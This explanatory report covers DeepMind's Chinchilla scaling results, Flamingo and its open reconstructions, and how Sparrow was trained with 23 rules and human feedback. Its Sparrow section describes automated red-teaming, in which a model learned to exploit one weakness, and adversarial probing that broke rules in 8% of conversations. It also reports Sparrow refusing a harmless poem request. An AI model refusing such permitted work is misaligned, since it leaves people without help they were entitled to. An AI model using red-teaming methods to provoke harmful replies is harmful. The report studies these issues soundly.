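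Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately distorted the model sizes. Multiplying every size by the same number changed the best ratio of training tokens to parameters but kept it steady as compute grew. Adding a fixed number of parameters to every model was more serious, because it affects small models most and makes the best ratio drift with compute. This matters for the dispute with Kaplan's team because researchers do not always count the parameters that convert tokens into lists of numbers. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that developers could still rely on Chinchilla, but they tested only the analysis, using Besiroglu and colleagues' data and code, and did not run a new experiment.

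Besiroglu and colleagues cite two other teams that trained their own models. Anil and colleagues (2023) also found that tokens and parameters should grow at about the same rate. Bi and colleagues (2024) found that better data lowers the best number of tokens per parameter, so that number is not always 20.

The choice of formula also matters. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) compares a Chinchilla-type formula with one that also includes the amount of text a model processes between updates. When both are fitted to the same experiments, they agree on the best model size only over a small range of compute. Czech and colleagues (2026), cited in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), reported systematic biases in the parabolas of the equal-compute method. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) reviews more than 50 papers on scaling laws and concludes that no known procedure guarantees a good fit, and that researchers often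 leave out details that others need to repeat their work. The evidence that model size and training data should grow roughly equally is strong, but a developer can't assume that an exact ratio will carry over to its own data and methods.

### Why newer models use more data

Most developers now train models on far more text than they would under Chinchilla's ratio. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has calculated the number of training tokens per parameter for many models.

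| Model | Date | Training tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 20 |
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 22 |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 29 |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 248 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | 438 |

Some recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, had 22 training tokens per parameter, or 400 counting only the parameters active for each token. All the models in the table except Chinchilla have downloadable weights, so the figures are weak evidence of how companies train the models they keep private.

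These developers are not necessarily ignoring DeepMind's result. Hoffmann and colleagues asked how to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute, and their answer leaves out the cost of using the model afterwards. Each token that a model reads or writes in use takes about 2N operations. For Gopher that is 560 billion operations, and for Chinchilla 140 billion. Over a model's lifetime, a developer spends roughly

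6ND + 2NT

where T is the number of tokens that the model processes in use. A company with many customers can save money by choosing a smaller N and compensating with a larger D.

According to the formula with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a model with 35 billion parameters could match Chinchilla's loss after training on about 3.6 trillion tokens, or just over 100 per parameter. Training it would take about 30% more compute than training Chinchilla, but running it would take half as much. Once it had processed about 2.5 trillion tokens for customers, the smaller model would have used less compute overall. The exact figures are uncertain because they extrapolate beyond most of the training runs used to fit the formula.

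*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also attributes the trend to developers' wish for models that are cheap to run. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds a more recent reason. Some developers now have a model attempt the same problem many times, which multiplies the cost of each use. With a fixed total budget for training and use, a smaller model can make more attempts, so it is worth training that model for even longer.

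### The ethics board's debate

DeepMind published the method, which gave every developer with enough chips a way to build a better model for the same money. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, told Time that the company's internal ethics board had considered whether releasing the research would be unethical, because it might help less scrupulous companies release more powerful systems without firm safeguards (*DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution*, 2023). He said one reason DeepMind published anyway was that "we weren't the only people to know" about the effect.

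The claim is plausible. DeepMind's method needed no secret data or unusual equipment, and each of its equal-compute runs used at most about half a percent of the compute used to train Gopher. Any company able to train a model like GPT-3 could have run similar experiments. Such a company would also have had a commercial reason to keep the results private, so the lack of public evidence does not prove Hassabis wrong.

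The models of the time suggest that few developers knew this. Even PaLM, which Google announced in April 2022, was trained on only 1.4 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI gives about 2 for BLOOM and 3 for GLM-130B, two large models that other groups released that July and August. But developers settle a model's size months before they finish it, so these figures reflect what they believed when they made their plans, and perhaps not what they had learned since. One exception was UL2, a Google model with 20 billion parameters, which appeared six weeks after the Chinchilla paper and was trained on a trillion tokens, or 50 per parameter. Its developers probably chose that amount before they could read DeepMind's results, but they could have done so without knowing the general law.

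Even if Hassabis was right, his reason does not fully resolve the ethics board's concern. The board worried about firms that might use the method carelessly, and those firms may not have already known about it. If two or three laboratories had privately discovered the effect, DeepMind's paper still revealed it to everyone else. His reason would be much stronger if another laboratory had been about to publish, because DeepMind's silence would then have delayed disclosure only briefly. Hassabis did not say who else knew or what they planned to do.

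Developers were spending large sums on the basis of Kaplan's law, so publishing a correction could also save money and energy. Smaller models would be cheaper to use as well. But careless developers would benefit from the same savings, so the case for publishing depended on how many developers DeepMind expected to be careless. The paper's closing discussion of ethics covers privacy, bias and abusive language in large datasets. It does not mention the danger that Hassabis later described to Time, so readers in 2022 could not tell from it that the board had weighed this risk.

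### Access to Chinchilla

DeepMind published the method but did not release the model. In Chinchilla's model card, dated March 2022, it ruled out public access in the same words as in Gopher's card. It recommended Chinchilla mainly for research on language models. Neither card gives a reason for the refusal or a date for reconsidering it.

Withholding Chinchilla's weights had more practical effect than withholding Gopher's. Chinchilla's weights took up about 140 gigabytes, a quarter of the space Gopher's needed, and would fit in the memory of nine of DeepMind's processor cores. Many more universities and companies could therefore have run it. Hoffmann and colleagues presented this as a major advantage of smaller models, but only DeepMind benefited from it directly, by building Flamingo and Sparrow on Chinchilla. Outsiders who wanted a similar model had to train their own, as Meta did with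 LLaMA-65B eleven months later.

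## How did Flamingo work, and could others rebuild it?

Flamingo extended Chinchilla to take in text mixed with images or video and write text in response. DeepMind announced it on 28 April 2022 in *Tackling multiple tasks with a single visual language model* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022). By the end of August 2023, two other projects had used the published design to build models that anyone could download. The largest of these models had 80 billion parameters, as many as Flamingo.

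### How the parts fit together

| Part | Parameters | Did training change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 435 million | No |
| Resampler | 194 million | Yes |
| Gated attention layers | 10 billion | Yes |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | No |

The vision encoder is a neural network that converts an image into a grid of features, which are lists of numbers describing parts of the image. DeepMind first trained it on captioned images, in batches of 16,384 image-caption pairs. The training made the numbers for each image similar to those for its own caption and different from those for the other captions in the batch. DeepMind then froze the encoder, meaning its parameters stayed fixed from then on.

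The number of features depends on the size of the image, and a video produces a separate grid of features for each frame. The resampler compresses any number of features to 64 visual tokens. It has 64 lists of numbers, learned in training, and each one uses attention to gather information from all the features. The language model therefore receives no more visual tokens for a video than for a single picture.

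Chinchilla could not use visual tokens, so DeepMind inserted 12 new blocks among its 80 layers, one before every seventh layer. In these blocks, each text token draws information from the visual tokens. A gate controls how much of the result reaches Chinchilla:

output = x + tanh(α) × f(x, v)

Here x is the list of numbers for a text token, v stands for the visual tokens, and f is the calculation in the new layer. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, and tanh(0) is 0. DeepMind set α to zero at the start, so the output was x and the whole system made the same predictions as Chinchilla.

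The new layers' parameters start out random, so without the gate they would have disrupted Chinchilla from the first step. The gate can let in visual information gradually as training moves α away from zero. Alayrac and colleagues tested the gate on a version of Flamingo with 3 billion parameters. They scored the model by averaging its results on five tasks, each expressed as a percentage of the best published result. Removing the gate lowered the score from 70.7 to 66.5 and made training unstable.

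Freezing the language model mattered even more. When the team let training change its parameters, the overall score fell to 62.7, apparently because the model lost some of what it had learned from text.

Each text token draws directly on only the most recent image before it. Information about earlier images still reaches the token through Chinchilla's ordinary attention to the earlier text. DeepMind trained Flamingo on at most five images at a time, yet the model could use 32 in a prompt. Letting each token draw directly on all the earlier images lowered the overall score by 7.2 points.

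### The training data

| Dataset | Contents | Size | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3W | Web pages with images in their original positions | 43 million pages, 185 million images | 1.0 |
| ALIGN | Images with short web descriptions | 1.8 billion images | 0.2 |
| LTIP | Images with longer descriptions | 312 million images | 0.2 |
| VTP | Short videos with descriptions | 27 million videos | 0.03 |

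The web pages, a dataset called M3W, were the most important training data. A page that alternates between text and images resembles a few-shot prompt that pairs images with the right answers. Without M3W, the small version's overall score fell from 70.7 to 53.4. Removing only the captioned images lowered it to 60.9, and removing only the videos lowered it to 67.3.

A web page doesn't indicate which image a sentence describes, so DeepMind chose at random, for each page, whether to link the text to the previous image or the next one. This choice was wrong about half the time, by DeepMind's account, but it worked slightly better than always choosing the same direction.

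DeepMind collected LTIP and VTP from fewer than ten websites with good descriptions. In a small experiment, a vision encoder trained only on LTIP did better than one trained only on ALIGN, which is almost six times as large. Training the full Flamingo model took 15 days on 1,536 of Google's chips.

### Results on 16 tasks

Alayrac and colleagues tested Flamingo on 16 tasks, including captioning, answering questions about images and videos, and recognising hateful memes. It beat every earlier result achieved with few or no examples. They also compared it with fine-tuned systems, which other researchers had trained further on thousands of examples of a particular task. Fine-tuned results existed for 15 of the tasks, and Flamingo beat the best one on six of these, using only 32 examples in its prompt. A caption in the paper gives the number as seven, but Flamingo leads on only six in the scores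 beside it.

| Task (results published in April 2022) | Flamingo, 32 examples | Best fine-tuned system | Examples used for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OKVQA, questions needing outside knowledge | 57.8 | 54.4 | 10,000 |
| MSVDQA, questions about videos | 52.3 | 47.9 | 27,000 |
| Flickr30K, image captions | 75.4 | 67.4 | 30,000 |
| iVQA, questions about instructional videos | 45.3 | 35.4 | 6,000 |
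| STAR, multiple-choice questions about videos | 42.2 | 36.7 | 46,000 |
| NextQA, questions about causes and order of events | 33.5 | 25.2 | 38,000 |
| VQAv2, general questions about images | 67.6 | 80.2 | 444,000 |
| COCO, image captions | 113.8 | 143.3 | 500,000 |
| YouCook2, captions for cooking videos | 86.8 | 138.7 | 10,000 |

The caption scores measure agreement with captions that people wrote and can exceed 100. DeepMind had used five of the 16 tasks to make design decisions, which could have inflated Flamingo's results on them. Only two of its six wins, OKVQA and MSVDQA, were among those five tasks. The team fine-tuned Flamingo on the nine tasks where it had trailed, and it then set new records on five of them.

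Flamingo was weaker at naming the main object in a picture. On ImageNet, a standard test of this skill, its best score was 77.3%, while its own vision encoder scored 77.9% without the language model. Putting more than 32 examples in the prompt brought little further improvement. Flamingo also sometimes gave an answer that fitted the question but not the picture, or guessed when the picture did not show the answer. Alayrac and colleagues suspected that patterns Chinchilla had learned from text contributed to these errors.

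The team looked for test images among the 185 million images in M3W and found 125 exact copies, too few to explain the results. As with Gopher, outsiders could not repeat the check or the tests.

### Bias, misuse and access

Alayrac and colleagues measured bias by comparing caption scores for photographs of different groups of people. With 32 examples, Flamingo scored 1.172 for women and 1.142 for men, and 1.128 for people with darker skin and 1.152 for those with lighter skin. None of the differences was statistically significant, though the team warned that a larger sample might reveal some that were. The test seems to have been weak, because even the difference of about 10% between darker and lighter skin when Flamingo was given no examples was not significant. The scores also measure only how closely Flamingo's captions matched human ones, so they could miss a stereotype found in both.

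The automatic classifier that DeepMind had used on Gopher flagged some of Flamingo's captions as potentially toxic, but the researchers read them and found none that were clearly toxic. They had used ordinary photographs and cautioned that sexual images or abusive prompts might produce worse results.

Alayrac and colleagues pointed out that models that learn a task from a few examples make it easier for people without expertise to build both helpful and malicious applications. Flamingo's model card lists deliberate misinformation and racist or sexist text as particular concerns. The researchers also hoped such models could help people with visual impairments, and they tested Flamingo on a set of questions designed for that purpose.

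The model card describes Flamingo as a research model and warns against using it in applications without further safety work. Unlike the cards for Gopher and Chinchilla, it has no entry on intended users and does not explicitly rule out public access. In a checklist at the end of the paper, the team said it had not supplied the code and data because they were "proprietary". DeepMind also declined to distribute the M3W, LTIP and VTP datasets, according to their datasheets. The paper gives no reason for withholding the weights and does not cite safety as a reason for withholding the code and data.

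### OpenFlamingo

Awadalla and Gao (2023), in *ANNOUNCING OPENFLAMINGO*, presented the first public reconstruction on 28 March 2023, eleven months after Flamingo. Their software built on two earlier reimplementations of Flamingo by independent programmers. Willison (2023) noted in *Announcing Open Flamingo* that the first model combined Meta's LLaMA 7B with CLIP, a vision encoder released by OpenAI. The model's licence allowed only non-commercial research.

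In August 2023, Gao, Awadalla and colleagues described five improved models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, in *OpenFlamingo*. The team came from the University of Washington, Stanford University, the open-data organisation LAION and several other institutions. It trained each model on 64 graphics processors supplied by Stability AI. The largest, OpenFlamingo-9B, used CLIP and the freely available language model MPT-7B. The team replaced DeepMind's captioned images with LAION-2B, a public collection of two billion captioned images, and replaced M3W with Multimodal C4, which contains 101 million sequences of text and images. The team used no video data.

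DeepMind had also built a 9-billion-parameter Flamingo, so the two can be compared at the same size.

| Task, with 32 examples | Flamingo (80 billion) | Flamingo-9B | OpenFlamingo-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 113.8 | 106.3 | 99.5 |
| Flickr30K | 75.4 | 72.8 | 61.3 |
| VQAv2 | 67.6 | 60.4 | 53.3 |
| OKVQA | 57.8 | 51.0 | 42.4 |
| TextVQA, questions about text in images | 37.9 | 32.6 | 23.8 |
| VizWiz, questions for people with visual impairments | 49.8 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
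| HatefulMemes | 70.0 | 63.5 | 53.8 |

Gao and colleagues reported that OpenFlamingo-9B averaged 89% of Flamingo-9B's performance when they chose the worked examples most similar to each test image. Without that selection, their published scores average 92% of Flamingo-9B's with no examples in the prompt, 90% with four random examples and 87% with 32. OpenFlamingo fell further behind as examples were added, and learning from examples was the ability DeepMind had most emphasised. Gao and colleagues thought the cause might be Multimodal C4, whose sequences typically contain only two images.

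These averages make the reconstruction look somewhat better than it was. OpenFlamingo's 53.8 on HatefulMemes is 85% of Flamingo-9B's score, but guessing would score 50. With 32 examples, OpenFlamingo-9B averaged about 78% of the full Flamingo model's score across the seven tasks.

OpenFlamingo was also only a partial test of what outsiders could do with the paper, because its team had links to DeepMind. Two of its authors listed Google DeepMind among their affiliations, and the team thanked Jean-Baptiste Alayrac and Antoine Miech, two of Flamingo's creators, for advice on reproducing the model.

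Gao and colleagues warned that their models had received no safety training and might produce inappropriate or inaccurate text. They argued that keeping such models closed had prevented academics from studying how web data affects safety. Other researchers soon built on OpenFlamingo to make models such as Otter, an assistant that follows instructions about images. OpenFlamingo was still in use in 2025, when *Leveraging OpenFlamingo for Multimodal Embedding Analysis of C2C Car Parts Data* applied it to listings for car parts.

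### IDEFICS

Hugging Face released IDEFICS, a full-size reconstruction of Flamingo. *Introducing IDEFICS* (2023) announced it on 22 August 2023, almost sixteen months after Flamingo, in versions with 9 and 80 billion parameters. Hugging Face built the larger one from Meta's LLaMA-65B and a CLIP model that LAION had trained.

The main new resource for IDEFICS was a dataset of web pages. *OBELICS* (2023) describes how researchers at Hugging Face and elsewhere gathered 141 million pages with 353 million images, about three times as many pages as M3W and nearly twice as many images. They published the dataset and their filtering rules. Hugging Face also trained IDEFICS on Wikipedia and two public collections of captioned images.

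In its model card for *IDEFICS*, Hugging Face described the model as "on par with the original model" on various tests of images and text. If so, IDEFICS came closer to Flamingo than OpenFlamingo did, partly because it was much larger. But this was the developer's own assessment, and parity on various tests does not mean IDEFICS matched Flamingo on all 16 tasks.

In April 2024, just under two years after Flamingo, the company released a successor to IDEFICS with 8 billion parameters, described in *Introducing Idefics2* (2024). Its licence permitted commercial use. Researchers at the company, quoted in *Hugging Face Idefics2* (2024), said the new model improved significantly on the first IDEFICS at a tenth of the size.

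### What outsiders could copy and what they had to replace

Alayrac and colleagues made the architecture easy to copy by publishing diagrams, pseudocode, the dimensions of each layer and the main training settings. Gao and colleagues adopted the same architecture. DeepMind had trained the special tokens that mark where images and passages of text begin or end, but for technical reasons Gao's team left them at random values in its 4-billion-parameter models. Those models then did worse than the 3-billion-parameter ones on most tasks. In a smaller experiment, the same change lowered the VQAv2 score by 12.1 percentage points.

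The design also reduced the training needed to copy Flamingo. Anyone who already had a language model and a vision encoder needed to train only the parts connecting them, which made up about an eighth of Flamingo's parameters.

Replacing the private components was harder. DeepMind had measured how much worse the 3-billion-parameter Flamingo became with public substitutes, partly to give other researchers results they could reproduce more easily.

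| Change to the 3-billion-parameter Flamingo | Overall score |
|---|---|
| None | 70.7 |
| Public captioned images instead of ALIGN and LTIP | 66.4 |
| CLIP instead of DeepMind's vision encoder | 64.9 |
| Language model trained on the public C4 collection instead of MassiveText | 62.8 |
| CLIP and public captioned images, with no web pages or videos | 54.7 |

The last row shows what an outsider could have achieved in 2022 without a replacement for M3W. The OBELICS paper criticized developers for neither releasing such datasets nor fully specifying how they collected them. But DeepMind had described its main filters and how it recorded the positions of images, and the M3W datasheet said an up-to-date version would be relatively cheap to collect. Withholding the dataset therefore did more to create work for others than to keep the method secret.

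Getting a good language model was probably the greater obstacle. Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, and the first OpenFlamingo model, which used it, appeared a month later. IDEFICS-80B also used LLaMA. Large open language models such as OPT-175B already existed in 2022, but the quality of the language model made a great difference. When Gao and colleagues replaced a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model with a newer one of about the same size, which its developer had also trained to follow instructions, accuracy on VQAv2 rose from 32.8% to 41.9%.

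The timing suggests that withholding Chinchilla delayed the reconstructions more than withholding the parts DeepMind had added to make Flamingo. This evidence is not conclusive, because the teams also needed time to assemble their datasets. DeepMind also could not control how long the delay lasted, since it ended once another company released a language model good enough to replace Chinchilla.

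## How was Sparrow trained, and why did it stay a research system?

Sparrow was a version of Chinchilla that DeepMind trained to answer questions in conversation, support its answers with text from the web and follow 23 written rules. DeepMind announced it on 22 September 2022 in *Building safer dialogue agents*, which described it as a "research model and proof of concept". Two studies of Gopher from earlier that year supplied much of the method.

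### Two earlier studies of Gopher

Developers usually look for a chatbot's faults by paying people to write provocative questions, which limits how many they can try. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a language model write the questions instead. They gave Gopher the opening of a list of questions to ask someone, collected half a million different questions from its continuations, and put them to a chatbot version of Gopher. A smaller model, trained on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots, flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive.

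The team also used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writing model for drawing out offensive replies. The rate of offensive replies rose above 40%, but the model had learned to exploit one weakness repeatedly, and 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" In other tests, the chatbot repeated passages from its training data and gave out real phone numbers as its own. Perez and colleagues recommended using the method alongside human testing, because a classifier can miss some kinds of harm entirely.

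The other study dealt with answers that users cannot check. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), Menick, Trebacz and colleagues trained Gopher to back each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. Their system, GopherCite, sent the user's question to Google Search and wrote several answers from the results. It could restrict quotations to text that appeared in the source. A second model, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, picked the best answer.

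Participants judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to show that it was true. GopherCite's answers met both criteria on 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of questions from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations taken from Reddit. When the team let it decline the third of the questions on which it was least sure, the figures rose to 90% and 80%. But Menick and colleagues warned that a quotation can support a false claim, and GopherCite treated every page that Google returned as trustworthy.

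### The 23 rules

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) combined these ideas in Sparrow. They limited it to conversations in which a user wants information, because success is easier to define there than in casual chat. They began with Chinchilla and a prompt containing a sample conversation, as DeepMind had done with Gopher. In the sample, the assistant tells a user with a tingling leg to ask a doctor, and says it has no family because it is a computer program. This prompted version of Chinchilla, with no further training, was the baseline for most of the tests.

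The team then divided good behaviour into short rules that a person could understand and apply one at a time.

| Group | Rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | 2 | Make no harmful generalisations about groups of people |
| Hate and harassment | 5 | Make no threats |
| Posing as a human | 4 | Do not claim to have feelings or opinions |
| Misinformation and advice | 7 | Give no financial advice, though general questions about investment are fine |
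| General harm | 1 | Say nothing that could be considered harmful |
| Helpfulness | 4 | Stay on topic |

Chinchilla rarely produced harmful text unless a user provoked it, so the researchers took most of the harm rules from published work, including Weidinger and colleagues' survey of risks. A legal expert at DeepMind helped word the rules on medical, legal and financial advice. The researchers based the helpfulness rules on mistakes that Chinchilla often made when prompted.

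Glaese and colleagues tested whether specific rules worked better than one broad rule against harm. They collected 1,078 conversations with prompted Chinchilla. In about half, participants tried to make it break a particular rule, and in the rest they tried to provoke harm of any kind. Other participants then rated the conversations against all the rules. Raters agreed more when asked about specific harms (0.53) than when asked about harm in general (0.37), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

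Specific rules also made rule violations easier to detect automatically. The team trained one classifier to check each rule separately and another to rate overall safety, using the same 538 conversations for both. Given a conversation that broke a rule and one that did not, the rule-by-rule classifier ranked them correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the other. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%. Needing less training data is an advantage because people have to provoke and read abusive text to produce it.

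The list of rules still had gaps. Among 566 conversations in which participants looked for harm of any kind, the researchers found at least 19 with a problem that no specific rule covered. In five of these, the chatbot gave advice on killing or poisoning people. In two others, it failed to direct a suicidal user to a helpline.

### Learning from people's judgements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that score highly on a second model, which is trained on human judgements. Sparrow's training used two scoring models, one to predict how much people would like a reply and one to predict whether it followed the rules. Participants provided the data for each model in separate tasks.

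In one task, participants saw an unfinished conversation with two to five possible continuations and chose the best. The team collected about 50,000 of these comparisons and reused another 23,412 from GopherCite. The preference model learned from them to give each reply a score, r, from which it predicts people's choices:

P(people choose reply i) = e^(rᵢ) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + … + e^(rₖ))

For example, if one of two replies scores a point higher, the model predicts that people will choose it about 73% of the time.

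The other task was adversarial probing. A participant received one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then recorded whether it had. The team collected 14,576 of these conversations. The rule model was trained to estimate the probability that Sparrow had followed a rule, given the conversation and the rule's text, so one model could check every rule.

Before using these models, Glaese and colleagues trained Chinchilla directly on replies that participants had preferred and on conversations in which it had kept to the rules. They call this supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning came next. Sparrow wrote a reply, the scoring models rated it, and an algorithm adjusted the parameters to make highly rated replies more likely. The reward for each reply was

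reward = preference score + average rule score − penalties for length and bad formatting

The researchers rescaled the first two terms so that neither would outweigh the other. They also penalised Sparrow for diverging too far from its starting model, since it might otherwise have learned to give the same high-scoring reply to everything.

DeepMind trained Sparrow on four kinds of conversation. Some began with ELI5 questions, some with exchanges that participants had started, and others with hostile questions that Chinchilla had generated using Perez and colleagues' method. The rest were Sparrow's own earlier conversations, in which it had generated both sides. As Sparrow improved, participants tested the new versions, and the team added the participants' judgements to the training data.

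Training Sparrow on people's preferences alone made its replies much more popular but also made it break the rules more often. Adding hostile conversations to the training reduced rule-breaking, as did adding the rule model's scores to the reward, and doing both reduced it most. People apparently liked some replies that broke the rules, so DeepMind could not rely on their preferences to make the chatbot safe.

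### How Sparrow answered a question

In one of the paper's sample conversations, a user asks for the speed of light and Sparrow gives it as 299,792,458 metres per second. The user then asks, "How about in water?" Sparrow handled a question like this in five steps:

1. It wrote four replies using only what it had learned in training.
2. It wrote two search queries based on the whole conversation, so a query could mention light even though the latest question did not.
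3. The software sent both queries to Google and kept up to two results for each. It cut each result to at most 500 characters around the passage that Google had picked out.
4. Sparrow wrote one reply from each of the four extracts.
5. The preference model and the rule model scored all eight replies, and the user saw the one with the highest combined score, along with any extract behind it.

The reply the user saw gave the speed of light in water as 225,000 kilometres per second and explained that water has a refractive index of 1.3. An extract from a page by the optics company Olympus appeared beside it.

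Glaese and colleagues call the last step reranking. The combined score for each reply was

score = e^r / (e^r + e^m) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here r is the reply's preference score, m is the average preference score on a set of held-back examples, and each p is the estimated probability that the reply follows one of the n rules. The first factor is 0.5 for a reply of average quality and rises towards 1 for better ones. The second is a kind of average of the p values. Reranking also determined whether Sparrow showed evidence. The preference model tended to give high scores to factual answers with good evidence and low scores to replies with unnecessary evidence, such as a quotation in answer to "How are you?"

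Because of the averaging, reranking discouraged rule-breaking but did not prevent it. Suppose a reply has a 1% chance of following one of the 23 rules and is certain to follow the other 22. It keeps about 82% of its score, because 0.01^(1/23) is about 0.82. It would still beat a reply of average quality that broke no rules if people preferred it more than about 61% of the time.

### How often the evidence supported the answer

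Glaese and colleagues paid participants to rate replies in conversations that each began with one of 200 test messages. Half were ELI5 questions, and the other half came from conversations in which people had asked Sparrow factual questions. When a reply to a factual question came with evidence, participants judged whether the reply was plausible and whether the evidence supported it.

| System | Plausible and supported | Replies rated |
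|---|---|---|
| Prompted Chinchilla, searching every time | 61% | 1,983 |
| Prompted Chinchilla, searching only when the model favoured it | 70% | 174 |
| Prompted Chinchilla, best of eight replies | 71% | 345 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, best of eight replies | 76% | 364 |
| Sparrow, best of eight replies | 78% | 220 |

Sparrow did much better than the version of Chinchilla that had to search every time, but reinforcement learning accounted for only a small part of the difference. When the model could choose from eight candidate replies, reinforcement learning added two percentage points over supervised fine-tuning alone, which is less than the margin of error. The paper gives that margin as 2.8 points for Sparrow and labels it a 90% confidence interval, but the formula printed beside it gives 4.6. Reinforcement learning seems to have helped more when there were fewer candidates. The version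 trained with it scored 68% when choosing between two replies, while the supervised version scored 57% with one. That is useful in practice because writing and scoring eight replies to every question takes a lot of computation.

The 78% applies only to replies that came with evidence. Sparrow provided evidence for 84% of the replies that participants thought needed it, so roughly two-thirds of those replies were both plausible and supported. Some of the replies without evidence were still appropriate, such as one that correctly declined to answer a medical question. Scores were lower on GopherCite's own ELI5 questions, where a version of Sparrow that always searched scored 54% and GopherCite scored 59%. With only 121 questions, that gap is too small to show which was better. Participants preferred Sparrow's answers 63% of the time, even though it was a quarter of GopherCite's size. Sparrow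 could also handle follow-up questions.

An answer supported by evidence could still be wrong. When a user asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, Sparrow replied that they burn them down, citing a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. In another conversation, it misread a score of 7.88 out of 10 for swimming as a time in seconds, then insisted that many people had swum 100 metres that fast.

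Glaese and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test of accuracy. Participants held 100 ordinary conversations with Sparrow and 100 with prompted Chinchilla without search, and some of the researchers checked the factual claims. They rated 63% of Sparrow's replies as true and around 80% as at least mostly true, compared with 44% rated true for prompted Chinchilla. The researchers were rating their own system, but they published the conversations with their ratings, so outsiders could check the result without access to Sparrow.

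### How often people could make it break the rules

In the final round of adversarial probing, Sparrow broke the rule under attack in 8% of conversations. DeepMind reported that the original dialogue model had broken rules roughly three times as often. The 8% figure covers only the 18 of 23 rules that participants tested, which left out the general rule against harm and the four on helpfulness. A conversation did not count as a failure if Sparrow kept the rule under attack but broke another. The participants were paid volunteers working through set tasks, and the users of a public chatbot would probably include some who were more skilled and persistent.

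Performance also varied between rules. Training brought no improvement on stereotypes, microaggressions (subtle expressions of bias), insults, medical advice or legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggested three causes:

- The web contains plenty of advice and prejudice that looks convincing. When a user kept claiming that women were bad at parking, Sparrow cited an article which said that researchers had found men to be better at it.
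- To protect participants, the team had collected less data on some of these rules.
- Many of the people who chose between replies had never worked on the rules, so they may have rewarded replies that broke them.

A shortage of data cannot fully explain the five failures. The rule model was trained on 1,168 ratings for medical advice and 562 for insults, but only 284 for sexual aggression, which was not among the five. The limits on data collection seem to have spared participants some distress. In 533 surveys completed after adversarial probing, only 12 people reported that the task had affected their well-being more than similar work without abusive language.

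The training also made Sparrow less versatile, and so a poor general assistant. It scored about the same as prompted Chinchilla on the MMLU exam questions, so it had not lost knowledge. But when a user asked for a short rhyming poem about AI, it refused, which was safe under the rules, saying that it was only a computer program and "not creative at all".

### Social bias

The rules applied to individual statements. They could stop Sparrow from claiming that women make bad scientists, but they could not detect that it rarely mentioned women when users asked about notable scientists. That kind of bias only becomes visible across many replies. Glaese and colleagues looked for it with questions that a model can answer either in line with a stereotype or against it. One example is a sentence in which a mechanic tells a customer that "she had fixed the car", followed by a question about who "she"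 is. They calculated

s = 2 × R / (R + C) − 1

where R is the number of answers that fit the stereotype and C the number that contradict it. A score of 0 means an even balance, and 1 means that every answer fits the stereotype.

Reinforcement learning raised the bias score from 0.06 to 0.10 on Winogender, a test of how models interpret pronouns. The score on Winobias, a similar test, changed little, but only because prompted Chinchilla was already heavily biased. On the harder Winobias questions, both models were about 36 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer fitted the stereotype.

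The clearest deterioration was on BBQ, which includes questions about people where the text does not give enough information and the right answer is "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, the average bias score on these questions rose from 0.05 to 0.10. It rose in 10 of the 11 categories, with larger increases for age, disability and physical appearance. The model also guessed on 35% of these questions, up from 13%. The bias score is the share of questions on which the model guesses, multiplied by a measure of how stereotyped its guesses are. On these averages, the extra guessing is enough to explain the whole increase, so the guesses themselves had probably not become more stereotyped.

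The BBQ results may not reflect ordinary use. With only the usual dialogue prompt, the model declined to answer any of the BBQ questions, so the researchers first showed it five worked examples. They still thought that a model that relied on stereotypes after seeing correct answers would probably do so elsewhere. Relying on stereotypes in BBQ answers did not count as breaking a rule, so a version of Sparrow could have broken no rules under adversarial probing and still have been more biased than the model it came from.

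### Who set the standards

DeepMind employees wrote the rules, with help from published research and their legal expert. The people who judged Sparrow were also a narrow group. All lived in the United Kingdom, spoke English as their first language and had a university degree, and 81% were white. Even so, when choosing the best of three replies, two people made the same choice only 67% of the time. A more varied group might have disagreed more, especially about what was insulting or prejudiced.

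Glaese and colleagues acknowledged these problems, writing that the rules would need "substantial expansion and refinement before real-world usage" and that users and the groups most affected should help to write them. They also warned that the method would enforce harmful rules as easily as good ones, so it matters who controls the list and whether users can see it. DeepMind added that it had worked only in English and would need to test the approach in other languages and cultures.

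Eugenio Zuccarelli, a data scientist at the American health company CVS Health, raised a more basic objection in an interview with the technology news site VentureBeat. He doubted that anyone could write down every rule a chatbot needs, particularly as standards change, and preferred systems that learn and update their own rules. That would save work, but outsiders would find it harder to see which standards a system follows, whereas critics could dispute Sparrow's written rules directly.

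### Why DeepMind did not release it

Geoffrey Irving, one of the three researchers who supervised the project, told VentureBeat in September 2022 that DeepMind had not deployed Sparrow because it had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types". When asked whether it might become a general assistant or a more specialised product, he replied, "We're not close to there." He also thought it was obvious that DeepMind's researchers could not be the only people deciding on the rules.

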